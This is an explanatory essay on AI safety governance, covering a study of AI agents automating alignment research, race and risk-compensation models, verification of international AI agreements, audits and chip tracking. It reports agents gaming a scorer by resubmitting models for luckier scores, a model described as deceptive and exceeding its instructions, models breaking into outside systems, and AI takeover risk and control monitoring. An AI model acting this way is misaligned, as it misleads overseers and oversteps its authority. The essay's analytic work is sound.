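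Five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper. A monitoring AI checked the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then had about half an hour on one AI chip to train the small model. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again.

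For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that went from 40% to 85% would close 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests. That mean is zero if the model fails to improve on even one test, so the agents couldn't do well by fixing the fault in only one setting. The program also disqualified methods that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The methods that passed therefore moved the trade-off curve outward, at least on these measures.

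According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the training hardware, while the people earned $150 an hour.

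The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts, and the best of 150 noisy scores will partly reflect luck. Anthropic's headline comparison is also misleading, because it sets the agents' 85% on deception against 20% for human researchers, which is the average of six people's proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%. The study is better evidence that agents can cheaply search through many methods than that they have better ideas.

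One experiment came closer to a commercial product. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, training on only about 2,400 examples raised the early version's score on a simulated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had chosen the data to raise the score on that same audit, which covered only the ten faults. Chen and colleagues measured only some of the model's abilities, and they didn't check whether the improvement would last through the long further training that a commercial model gets.

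The study therefore doesn't show that agents can make a large deployed model safe. Some faults are too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test for them, and others may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Good test scores can also be misleading. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios like those in a test could nearly eliminate the bad behaviour on that test without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere. After its models broke into outside systems in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such serious misalignment.

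The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model, hoping for a luckier score. The monitor caught these, but unintentional mistakes may be harder to catch. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing work with systematic errors, even without trying to sabotage it. If neither people nor other AI systems noticed the errors, the developer would be confident in a system that wasn't safe.

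### When the developer has to satisfy someone else

Shlegeris's model assumes that the developer chooses the measures that add the most safety for their cost. He thinks this often won't be true, because a company under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will choose whatever satisfies them most cheaply. If employees are angry about one highly visible risk, managers may spend the whole safety budget on it and ignore a worse one.

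In principle, a regulator could avoid this by limiting the total risk, for example by capping the chance of an AI takeover that a company may run each year. The company would then have a reason to look for the cheapest way to actually reduce risk. Shlegeris doesn't expect this to work, because he thinks companies will run risks of perhaps 10% or 20% a year, which would seem insane to any regulator who believed the figure. A company under such a limit would therefore produce an assessment with a much lower number, which he would almost certainly think was wrong.

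He concludes that people should also judge a safety measure by how easily they can get a company to adopt it. That depends partly on cost, but also on whether outsiders understand the measure, which groups support it and whether anyone can verify it. Suppose two safeguards cost the same. The first halves a risk but leaves no record for an inspector to examine. The second removes a third of the risk and keeps a log that the company can't alter. A reasonable developer would choose the first. A regulator who doesn't trust the developer might do better to require the second, because without a log the company could skip the work and claim to have done it.

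This brings Shlegeris much closer to the case for governance technology. If engineers found a way to verify the more effective safeguard, the regulator could require it instead, and the public would get more safety at the same cost to the company. He already prefers techniques that work even when the company using them isn't very sincere. That is one reason he has favoured AI control, which outsiders can evaluate more reliably than alignment. He still puts more emphasis on choosing the right safeguards and demands than on building new tools for inspectors.

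### How alignment work can go astray

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gave governments and charitable foundations an early warning that funding alignment in general may just replace money that companies would have spent anyway. Alignment makes a product more useful as well as safer, so companies already have good reason to pay for it. The paper recommends giving priority to work that reduces large-scale risks a lot relative to how much it improves the product, such as research on detecting deception. Together with Shlegeris's argument, this suggests that outside researchers should look for techniques that are cheap enough for companies to adopt but not profitable enough for them to develop themselves.

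Guest and colleagues also describe how alignment work could increase the danger. If it makes a model more useful, the model earns more money, which the developer can spend on building a more powerful one. The paper also covers two dangers that Krueger raises, the "ditch of danger" and an obedient model with a dangerous owner.

Successful alignment can also create a false sense of security. In 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that behaved in strikingly misaligned ways, although existing training methods could probably have made it less erratic. Guest and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's failure to use them may have been good for the world. The chatbot did little damage and made many people aware of misalignment, whereas a better-behaved one might have reassured them about future systems for which the same methods wouldn't work.

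The paper still strongly supports alignment research, because it predicts that society will be able to manage these problems. Many of its proposed remedies are forms of governance, such as outside audits of high-risk systems, licensing authorities that can block a dangerous release, and limits on who can use very large computing clusters.

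## The case that institutions matter more than tools

Audits, licences and limits on computing clusters all need an authority with the power and the will to impose them. Some critics think this is the hard part, and that better instruments for inspectors won't make it much easier. Several of them were responding to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In this scenario, known as Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Each country can also destroy much of the other's AI computing power if the deal breaks down. Plan A depends on a great deal of monitoring equipment, some of which doesn't exist yet.

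### Evidence that nobody acts on

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the American and Chinese governments could both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which he expects Washington to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment, and better monitoring would not remove either government's objection.

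Suppose two countries each value a joint slowdown at 10 points, but each fears that the other will cheat and counts that risk as a loss of 12, so neither signs. If inspections cut the risk to 2, the deal is worth 8 to each and both sign. But if the terms would also shrink one country's technological lead, which it counts as a loss of 15, the deal is worth −7 to that country, and perfect inspections would only raise this to −5.

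A government may also be unable to carry out a deal it wants. Friedman points out that states are good at different tasks. China can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly, but it is badly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. The United States has stronger courts and more private expertise, but less power to tell companies what to do. International bodies may not make up for these weaknesses. Chatham House, a London think tank, finds that most of them lack the enforcement powers, speed and technical skill that governing AI would require.

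Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, criticizes Plan A for having no procedure for settling disagreements. In one scene, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release, and the research is public. Chinese regulators think it is fine and American ones want to ban it, so the two countries' leaders threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban. The critique argues that countries usually sign agreements to get something better, such as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes. One of Plan A's authors replied that they would welcome a better structure, and that even muddling through with public research would improve on the present situation.

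Officials can also ignore what the instruments detect. John Jerome, in a comment on *AI 2040*, noted that the evidence can appear and the people in charge "can still explain it away". He was referring to the plan's appendix on how the deal might fail, in which regulators defer to companies and leaders underestimate the risks of systems they approve. Companies and governments likewise responded to very few of the UN's methane alerts at first.

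Supporters of verification answer that tools can affect political will. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether countries can check it, so research today could widen what politicians can agree to later. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND report, adds that a severe scare can push even rivals to cooperate quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did. This supports Steinhardt's advice to build the tools in advance. Friedman himself calls verification research a sensible investment, but he would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse.

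Some people who want a slowdown also think politics is the main obstacle. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents its proposal as technically workable if countries adopted it at once, but acknowledges that the political will did not yet exist. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that a slowdown needs no new technology. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of computer use.

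That would expose a lot of secrets, though according to the commentary, each country can already steal most of them. A government that disagrees might still accept a sealed device that reveals only whether a company kept a rule. Tools and political will can partly replace each other, because a government that wants a deal less will insist on less intrusive checks.

It takes evidence to establish whether fear of cheating is what blocks a particular deal. If a government would reject the terms even if it knew everyone would comply, engineers can't do much to change that.

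### Rules that miss their purpose

An inspector can correctly certify that a company followed a rule that protects nobody. The RAND report examines whether a developer stayed below a limit, either on the number of operations used to train a model or on the model's score on a risk test. It says a separate analysis is needed to determine whether staying below the limit prevents the harm that worried policymakers.

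Suppose a government bans training runs above 10²⁵ operations to prevent models that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the first such model would need 3 × 10²⁵. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same ability to a third each year, the model would need 10²⁵ operations after one year and about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after two. A company could then build it legally, and even perfectly accurate compute measurements would show that the company had complied.

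The government could instead write a rule about what models can do, but it would need good tests. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, raises the same concern as Taylor, that testing is falling behind. It adds that this would still be a problem even if evaluators had solved the security problems and could confirm that they were testing the right model.

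In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) sees the same difficulty with the danger that people lose control of AI. She works at METR, so she is not opposed to testing, but she worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies' claims about this danger are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a model scores well on alignment tests just because it was trained to pass them.

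The RAND report replies that much of the equipment would be useful under many different rules. To test a model for anything, a verifier first has to establish which model, data and code the developer used. Once it can do that, it can later replace a poor test with a better one. This is a good reason to build tools that identify models, but a weaker reason to build devices that only count operations, since those help only with rules about operations. The report also suggests that regulators set cautious thresholds where they can't target a danger precisely, and review them as they learn more.

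Researchers can find out how well compute or a test score predicts a particular dangerous ability, but how much risk a government should accept is a political judgment that research can't settle. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a 1963 dispute between Washington and Moscow over the number of yearly inspections, which was also a political judgment.

### Audits that reassure too easily

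An audit can be worse than useless if it convinces people that somebody has dealt with a problem. This can happen even when every auditor is honest. Suppose a company's safeguards are inadequate, but the evidence is so unclear that each auditor has an even chance of approving them. If the company privately asks five auditors who work independently, the chance that at least one approves is 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). The company then publishes a favorable report and withholds the others. A regulator who reads it will be more confident in the safeguards and less likely to investigate further.

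Cotra worries about AI companies hiring "overly-friendly evaluators". If an evaluator investigates a company and reports only a general verdict, nobody else can tell whether the investigation was any good. She wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Scientists outside the industry would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but have less to gain from faster development, so they may accept different trade-offs between safety and speed. Publication could also help companies learn from one another's safety work, which they rarely share privately.

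Publication has limits. METR published an appendix on its methods with its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face break-in, but it didn't publish its prompts or code. Companies will also want to remove trade secrets from reports, and readers still have to trust that the evaluator isn't lying. In the example of the five auditors, publishing the evidence behind the favourable report would help, but requiring the company to register every audit before it starts would help more, and this institutional fix requires almost no technology.

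Researchers should be able to measure how serious the problem is. They could count how often evaluators publish findings that embarrass the companies they investigate, and track whether the companies then change anything. They could also give the same evidence to several independent teams and see how often those teams agree with the original verdict.

### Who else could use the tools

Séb Krier, a critic quoted at length in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, objects that Plan A's verification system is meant to catch anyone who breaks the deal and does little to stop governments from abusing it. He thinks the worst abuses of power have come more often from states than from businesses, so transferring power from AI companies to governments is a poor solution.

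He singles out network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* explains why they could be intrusive. If people use AI for most of their work, a government that can read this data can read a company's plans or a politician's campaign strategy. Plan A would reserve a small amount of computing power for services that keep no record of what users ask. It caps computing power with guaranteed privacy at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip), with a weaker, probabilistic form of privacy at 100 million, and with neither at 100 billion. If the world reached all three caps, about one millionth of the computing power would have the full guarantee.

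Plan A replies that the US government can already look inside data centres and has emergency powers over companies. The taps would let the public and other countries see what Washington can already see. One author added that the plan would still work with much more private use. This is only a partial answer, because a government that may legally inspect a data centre can do much less than one with equipment inside reading everything.

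Scott Alexander gives a better reply in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares Plan A's chip rules to American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require manufacturers and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. Those rules are annoying but haven't produced a police state, and AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer, larger companies make them. He also points out that banks already track ordinary payments, and that OpenAI staff debated whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police months before that person killed eight people in Canada.

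His comparison works well for registering chip factories and data centres, but less well for taps, which can reach the conversations of people who own no AI chips. He mentions that even with medicines, pharmacies must enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can read.

The tools might also entrench the companies and countries that already lead. Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download. Alexander accepts that this is a real drawback. To compensate, the plan would make companies publish their algorithms, and it predicts that about ten companies will have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. But Alexander warns that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban and drop the publication requirement.

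The RAND report recommends safeguards such as monitoring only projects that use thousands of chips and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing companies or states to expose their secrets. A device that can't read private messages is much better than a rule against reading them, because engineers can test what the device is able to read and who can change its software, while nobody can test whether a future government will keep its promises.

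### Resilience and more than one line of control

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that AI companies and many of their critics pay too little attention to institutions. It charts views about AI by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow this transformation, such as regulation and the habits of organisations. Executives who expect a century of progress in a few years take only the technology seriously, as do critics who see slowing AI as the main way to keep people safe. Others understand the bottlenecks but treat existing institutions as fixed and try to protect them from change.

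One overlooked position takes seriously both the speed of AI progress and the slowness of institutions. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask how regulators could make trials faster and more efficient, rather than concluding that AI will change little. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences, with alignment as only one part. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected part.

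The company with the server agent could become more resilient by keeping backups that the agent can't reach. This wouldn't make the agent safer or let outsiders inspect it, but the company would lose an afternoon to a mistake instead of the whole business. On a larger scale, preparation could halve the damage from the $10 trillion accident. The developer could still lose its whole $1 trillion, so it would have just as much reason to prevent the accident, and everyone else would be better off. Much of this work remains to be done. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that critical infrastructure in the United States is adopting AI faster than people can safeguard against the risks.

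People who favour a slowdown reply that resilience takes time. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that if new weapons or mass unemployment arrive too quickly, governments will be left with emergency measures. The RAND report suggests a way to combine the two approaches. It says verification is unlikely to keep dangerous abilities out of the world forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving, but it could monitor the newest systems while other people build defences against them.

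The time available depends partly on whether AI can automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, which is wise because such results can go out of date within months.

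Even a government that prefers controls shouldn't rely on just one. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It cites chip smuggling and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built a highly competitive model with limited access to computing power. It recommends compute thresholds, limits on who can run which queries on a model, and checks on who uses powerful AI through the cloud. It says all three together would be much harder to get around than one or two.

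That is true only if an adversary has to get around all three. A country that smuggles in enough chips to train and run its own model doesn't need an account with an American cloud company. The RAND report argues more generally that a cheater will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a second check helps most when it covers the same route as the first. Chatham House adds that gaps open between countries when each makes its own rules. American and Chinese companies dominate AI infrastructure, so the controls last only as long as the American or Chinese government wants to maintain them. Chatham House advises other countries to spread their digital infrastructure across like-minded states.

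## Does competition cancel the gains from cheaper safety?

A company that buys a better filter for its server agent can then give the agent access to the customer database too, and end up with about as many accidents as before. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation. The case for cheaper safety depends heavily on how much developers compensate, and competition gives them a reason to compensate a lot, because their rivals can buy the same filter.

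### Risk compensation and the performance boundary

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled this problem for AI in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to turn the model into a web app, introduces it with a hypothetical case. Suppose researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and explain it to every company and government. Why might the systems that companies release a few years later be as risky as ever?

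In the model, each company chooses a point on the trade-off curve. More performance makes it more likely to beat its rivals, but also more likely to cause a disaster. After the breakthrough, the company would be safer if it kept its performance the same. But extra performance is now less dangerous too, so the company wants more of it, and its rivals have to follow or fall behind. This can cancel the entire gain in safety, whereas drivers with seatbelts usually offset only part of theirs by driving less carefully.

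They can't do this if they have already reached what the group calls the performance boundary, the point at which more performance becomes prohibitively expensive. For companies at the boundary, every safety improvement lowers the risk. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be there, so, oddly, safety research helps most when developers are reckless. Developers with a large safety budget, as Redwood Research uses the term, stay well below the boundary and may use a small safety improvement entirely to increase performance. For them, total risk starts to fall only once safety becomes cheap enough that they reach the boundary. Even then, some of the gain may be lost if the improvement also encourages new technology that moves the boundary.

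In the model, a safety breakthrough can also increase total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because it requires the breakthrough to work at every level of performance and a particular formula to determine who wins.

### A race between two firms

A small example, made for this text as an illustration and much simpler than the published model, shows how the gain can vanish. Two firms race to build a powerful AI system. The first chooses performance p and the second chooses q. The first wins with probability p/(p+q), so a firm with twice its rival's performance wins two times out of three. The winner releases its system, which causes a disaster with probability cp. Safety research lowers c, the danger that comes with each unit of performance. A firm gets 1 if it wins and no disaster follows, and otherwise gets nothing. The first firm's expected payoff is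 therefore

$$u = \frac{p}{p+q}\,(1-cp)$$

Raising p increases the first factor and reduces the second. The two effects balance at the best choice, where q(1 − cp) = cp(p + q). The firms are identical, so p equals q in equilibrium, when neither can gain by changing its choice alone. The condition then becomes 1 − cp = 2cp, or cp = 1/3.

The risk is one third whatever c is. If c is 0.01, each firm chooses a performance of about 33. If researchers halve c, each firm doubles its performance to about 67 and the risk stays at one third. The firms don't benefit from the research either, because each still wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.333.

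Now suppose that nobody can build a system with performance above 50. When researchers halve c from 0.01 to 0.005, both firms raise performance to 50, and the risk falls to 25%. The next halving reduces the risk to 12.5%, because neither firm can raise performance any further.

### Adding a limit that someone can check

Suppose instead that the firms agree to keep the risk at 5%, and an inspector can verify that they do. Each firm still wins half the time, and now gets 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. Both are better off than in the race, although their performance is only 15% of what it was.

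But each firm has an incentive to cheat. If its rival sticks to 5%, a firm does best by running a risk of about 18%. It then wins 78% of the time and gets about 0.64, while the honest firm gets 0.21. Without an inspector, neither firm can trust the other, and both go back to racing. If a cheat who is caught gets nothing, a chance of detection above about 26% makes complying the better choice. Catching one cheat in three would be enough, though whether an inspector could do that depends on the inspection technology. A stricter limit would require a higher chance of detection. With a limit of 1%, a firm that cheats alone gets 0.82, and the chance of detection has to exceed 40%.

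Cheaper safety is still valuable under the risk limit, because halving c lets both firms offer twice the performance at the same 5% risk. But the inspector has to measure risk, which nobody can do well for advanced AI. A regulator might be able to limit performance instead, perhaps using compute as a rough stand-in. That would work like the performance boundary. With c at 0.01, a performance limit of 5 gives a risk of 5%, and halving c cuts the risk to 2.5%.

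In this version, the two kinds of technical work depend on each other. The limit prevents the firms from trading their extra safety for speed, and the research makes whatever the limit allows less dangerous. But a lower c also makes cheating less dangerous for the cheat, so the inspector needs a 33% chance of detecting it, up from 26%.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The formula for winning matters a great deal. In the example, the ratio of the firms' performance determines who wins, so one more unit counts for less as both firms advance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use the same formula. Other models use the difference in performance. If the first firm wins with probability

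$$\frac{e^{mp}}{e^{mp}+e^{mq}}$$

where m sets how much a small lead matters, the equilibrium risk is 1 − 2c/m. With m at 0.025, halving c from 0.01 to 0.005 raises performance from 20 to 120 and the risk from 20% to 60%. This is the rare case in which safety research backfires. Both formulas are reasonable guesses about how races work, so the algebra can't settle whether safety research helps.

The kind of safety improvement matters too, because competition most easily cancels improvements that make extra performance less dangerous. Suppose that the winner's system also has a 10% chance of causing a disaster unrelated to its performance, and that the total risk is then 40%. If researchers remove this fixed danger, the total falls to 33%, so competition cancels only a third of the gain.

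The firms in the example also don't care whether they lose to a rival or to a disaster. If a disaster caused by either firm made each of them lose as much as it would gain by winning, the risk would settle at one fifth. A liability law might have this effect, but halving c would still not change the risk.

A lab can cancel the gains from safety work even without competitors. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell considers a single lab that chooses its AI's capability, C, after other people have done an amount S of safety work. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The lab's payoff is C + k if it avoids a catastrophe and zero if it doesn't, where k is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. Its best choice is C = S − k. If k is zero, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 37% however much safety work others do. If k is 1, increasing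 S from 2 to 4 leads the lab to raise C from 1 to 3, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls from 61% to 47%.

Trammell wants to help people who know a field decide whether the effect applies there, and doesn't argue that it is large for AI. One commenter replied that it applies only if labs are holding back a lot because of safety, and doubted that they were. If they aren't, safety work is simply good. Trammell agreed that labs weren't holding back much at the time, but thought they would hold back more once AI offered enormous benefits along with large risks, which would make compensation stronger.

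The firms' beliefs also matter. If both firms in the race wrongly think that researchers have halved c, they double their performance and the real risk doubles to two thirds. Another commenter on Trammell's post therefore suggested telling people when a safety project has achieved less than they think. An independent test that does this could reduce risk even if no law referred to it, as long as the firms believed the result.

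### When transparency backfires

Some tests reveal how close a firm's rivals are, which can be dangerous. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states racing to build a powerful military technology. Each state starts with a certain capability and decides how much performance to give up for safety. The paper compares a case in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public.

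Publishing the states' capabilities can make the race safer if the states learn that they are far apart, because the leader can be careful and still win. If they learn that they are close, each may neglect safety to get ahead. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, suppose that making the technology completely safe lowers performance by one unit, and that a state values its rival's safe victory at a tenth of its own. A leader that is 0.9 units ahead makes its technology completely safe. One that is 0.45 ahead accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and one that is 0.09 ahead accepts 90%.

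In real races, the better performer may lose through bad luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues use a parameter m, which they call decisiveness, to measure how reliably a small lead brings victory. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners improves a state's chances too little to be worth the danger. Publishing capabilities is then safer than keeping them private, because its main effect is to stop states from racing to catch up with rivals who aren't ahead. In their simulations, the threshold is m = 6, where a lead of 0.1 units gives a 65% chance of winning. Above it, publishing makes the race more dangerous if the rivals are hostile enough.

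They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviets had 4. Better information might have slowed the Americans down. But accurate information also made them hurry in 1957, when the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite showed that a rival they had underestimated was only slightly ahead. South Africa avoided setting off a race by building its six nuclear weapons in secret. They chose these examples to illustrate a model. Sputnik is also better evidence about speed than about risk, because a satellite launch was unlikely to cause a disaster for both sides.

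Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and they spent far more on it and kept it much more secret. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues tentatively conclude that publishing capabilities seems helpful, at least in the early, uncertain stages. They also warn against relying too much on any one model, including theirs. AI developers can now predict some of the improvement that extra compute will bring, which suggests a more decisive race, but nobody has measured m for AI.

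This result is awkward for people who build transparency tools, because a public register of every company's chips, or a table of their models' most dangerous abilities, might show two hostile rivals that they are nearly tied. A tool that shows only whether each company has stayed under an agreed limit reveals much less. It would still let each firm in the worked example see whether the other was cheating, which is the information they needed.

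### More competitors and more resources

Adding firms to the race usually makes it more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed, so AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. Equilibrium risk also rises in the worked example, from 33% with two firms to 40% with three and 47% with ten.

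Past a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has negative expected value for the firms, yet they keep racing. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that they do so "because other firms are racing." For example, say winning is worth 10 to a firm, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and the chance of a catastrophe is 15% whoever wins. Even a firm that was certain to win would expect to lose 6.5 (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100), so two equal firms would both be better off if neither built AGI. But a firm that drops out alone expects to lose 15, because its rival carries on and a catastrophe would hurt both, while a firm that stays in, with an even chance of winning, expects to lose 10.75.

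States may face the same problem. Tan points out in *The Suicide Region* that standard investment theory predicts delay when a project is extremely uncertain. Yet the United States and China are speeding up AGI development while acknowledging the risk of global catastrophe. Tan models AGI as a race to move first.

In the Chicago model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources make AGI safer if there are few enough firms for it to be worth having, and more dangerous if there are too many. Jensen and colleagues also find that cheaper compute can help or hurt. A higher compute price makes two identical developers safer only if higher performance makes safety hard enough to achieve. A small subsidy to one developer can increase the danger by making the race closer, while a very large one can put that developer so far ahead that it can be careful. So a government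 that restricts chips to improve safety could make a race between two leading companies more dangerous.

The Chicago economists also find that a firm can sometimes help itself by committing to go more slowly, because its competitors then slow down too. In the worked example, if one of the two firms convinces the other that it will run a risk of only 28%, the other cuts its risk from 33% to 32%. The committed firm's payoff rises slightly, from 0.333 to 0.337, and total risk falls to about 30%. If the firm alone commits to 5%, its payoff drops to 0.21. A firm therefore gains from a unilateral promise only if the promise is modest, and to get from 33% to 5% the firms need a limit that binds both of them. In either case the promise has to be believable, and verification tools would help make it so.

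Competition may also give AI companies a self-interested reason to ask for regulation. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with competitors. That fits the companies' support for *Pacing the Frontier*, and it doesn't make the rules less useful. The economists also see merit in a government-backed AI project that puts safety before speed, which could encourage private firms to be more cautious.

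### What companies have done

AI companies sometimes slow down even when no rule requires it. OpenAI held back its Astra model in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the company also stopped training new models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and used the time to strengthen its internal safeguards.

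OpenAI went further in September, when it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October after its researchers raised concerns during internal tests (Reuters, in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). OpenAI had expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

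This case shows that competition doesn't force a leading company to release everything it can build. It doesn't refute the race models, because the firms in the worked example also hold back, refusing to release any system with a risk above one third. OpenAI's decision suggests that the company was operating below the performance boundary, at least that month, which is where risk compensation is strongest. If a new training method had made GPT-6.1 Astra slightly more honest, OpenAI might have released it, giving the public a more capable system that had only just passed the test.

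The decision may also have done little harm to OpenAI's business. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna just a week before, so its customers already had new models to use. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and a company might shelve it for that reason alone. OpenAI chose the tests and the pass mark itself. Outsiders can't tell how many other models barely passed, or whether the company would have made the same decision if a rival had been about to overtake it. Cancelling a release also doesn't prevent a company from using the model internally, although OpenAI says it now has an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use.

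Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some model work, days after Anthropic had said that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. A company would say this if its safeguards were good enough, but also if it was responding to better safeguards by taking more risk. Telling these cases apart would require comparing the remaining danger with the danger before the safeguards existed. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a commercial reason to judge themselves favorably. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that the future of efforts like OpenAI's pause would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. He also thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause,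 so pressure from staff may explain part of the company's caution.

Studying many decisions would give better evidence. Each time a safeguard became much cheaper, as Anthropic's jailbreak filter did, researchers could record whether the developer then had fewer incidents or released something more dangerous. They could also check whether developers with a close rival offset more of the safety gain by taking extra risks than those with a comfortable lead. Car racing already has data of this kind, and the NASCAR studies that Trammell cites found especially strong evidence that drivers respond to safer cars by driving more dangerously.

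## Can AI chips be found and tracked?

In the two-firm race, both firms keep to an agreed limit if an inspector catches slightly more than a quarter of violations. If the limit is on compute, the inspector first has to find the chips, which should be easier than finding a stolen algorithm.

Very few companies can make the best AI chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins an AI chip to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that governments could monitor production because so few plants are involved. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip.) A newcomer couldn't replace these companies quickly, because new factories take years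 to build. A chip shortage was already slowing the construction of AI data centres in 2026, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

Chips also need a lot of power. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes.

Still, a manufacturer doesn't always know who its customers are. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, mentions an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to get more than two million chips from TSMC.

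Inspectors would have to follow new chips out of the factory, locate chips that known customers already own, and find data centres that nobody has declared. These jobs get harder in roughly that order.

### Following new chips

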